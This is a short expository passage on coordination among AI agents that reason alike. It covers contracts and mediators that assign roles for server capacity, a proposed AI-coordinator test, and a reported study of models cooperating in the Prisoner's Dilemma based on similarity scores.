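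Contracts and mediators can also help agents that reason alike, but only if they assign the agents different roles. A contract that charges every agent the same amount for using the large server could send all nine to the small one. A mediator acting for all of them could send seven to the large server and two to the small one. Ezaki and colleagues propose testing a similar idea, in which an AI coordinator assigns jobs one at a time and tracks the remaining capacity. They would compare it with an ordinary scheduling program, which might work just as well.

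Similar reasoning can help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome requires everyone to make the same choice, so agents that expect to choose alike have a reason to cooperate, since each can expect the others to do the same. Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when they learned that their partner was similar to them. However, they responded in much the same way when the similarity score was arbitrary, and they tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An agent choosing between two servers with limited capacity could not tell from the score which one to choose, even if the score were accurate.
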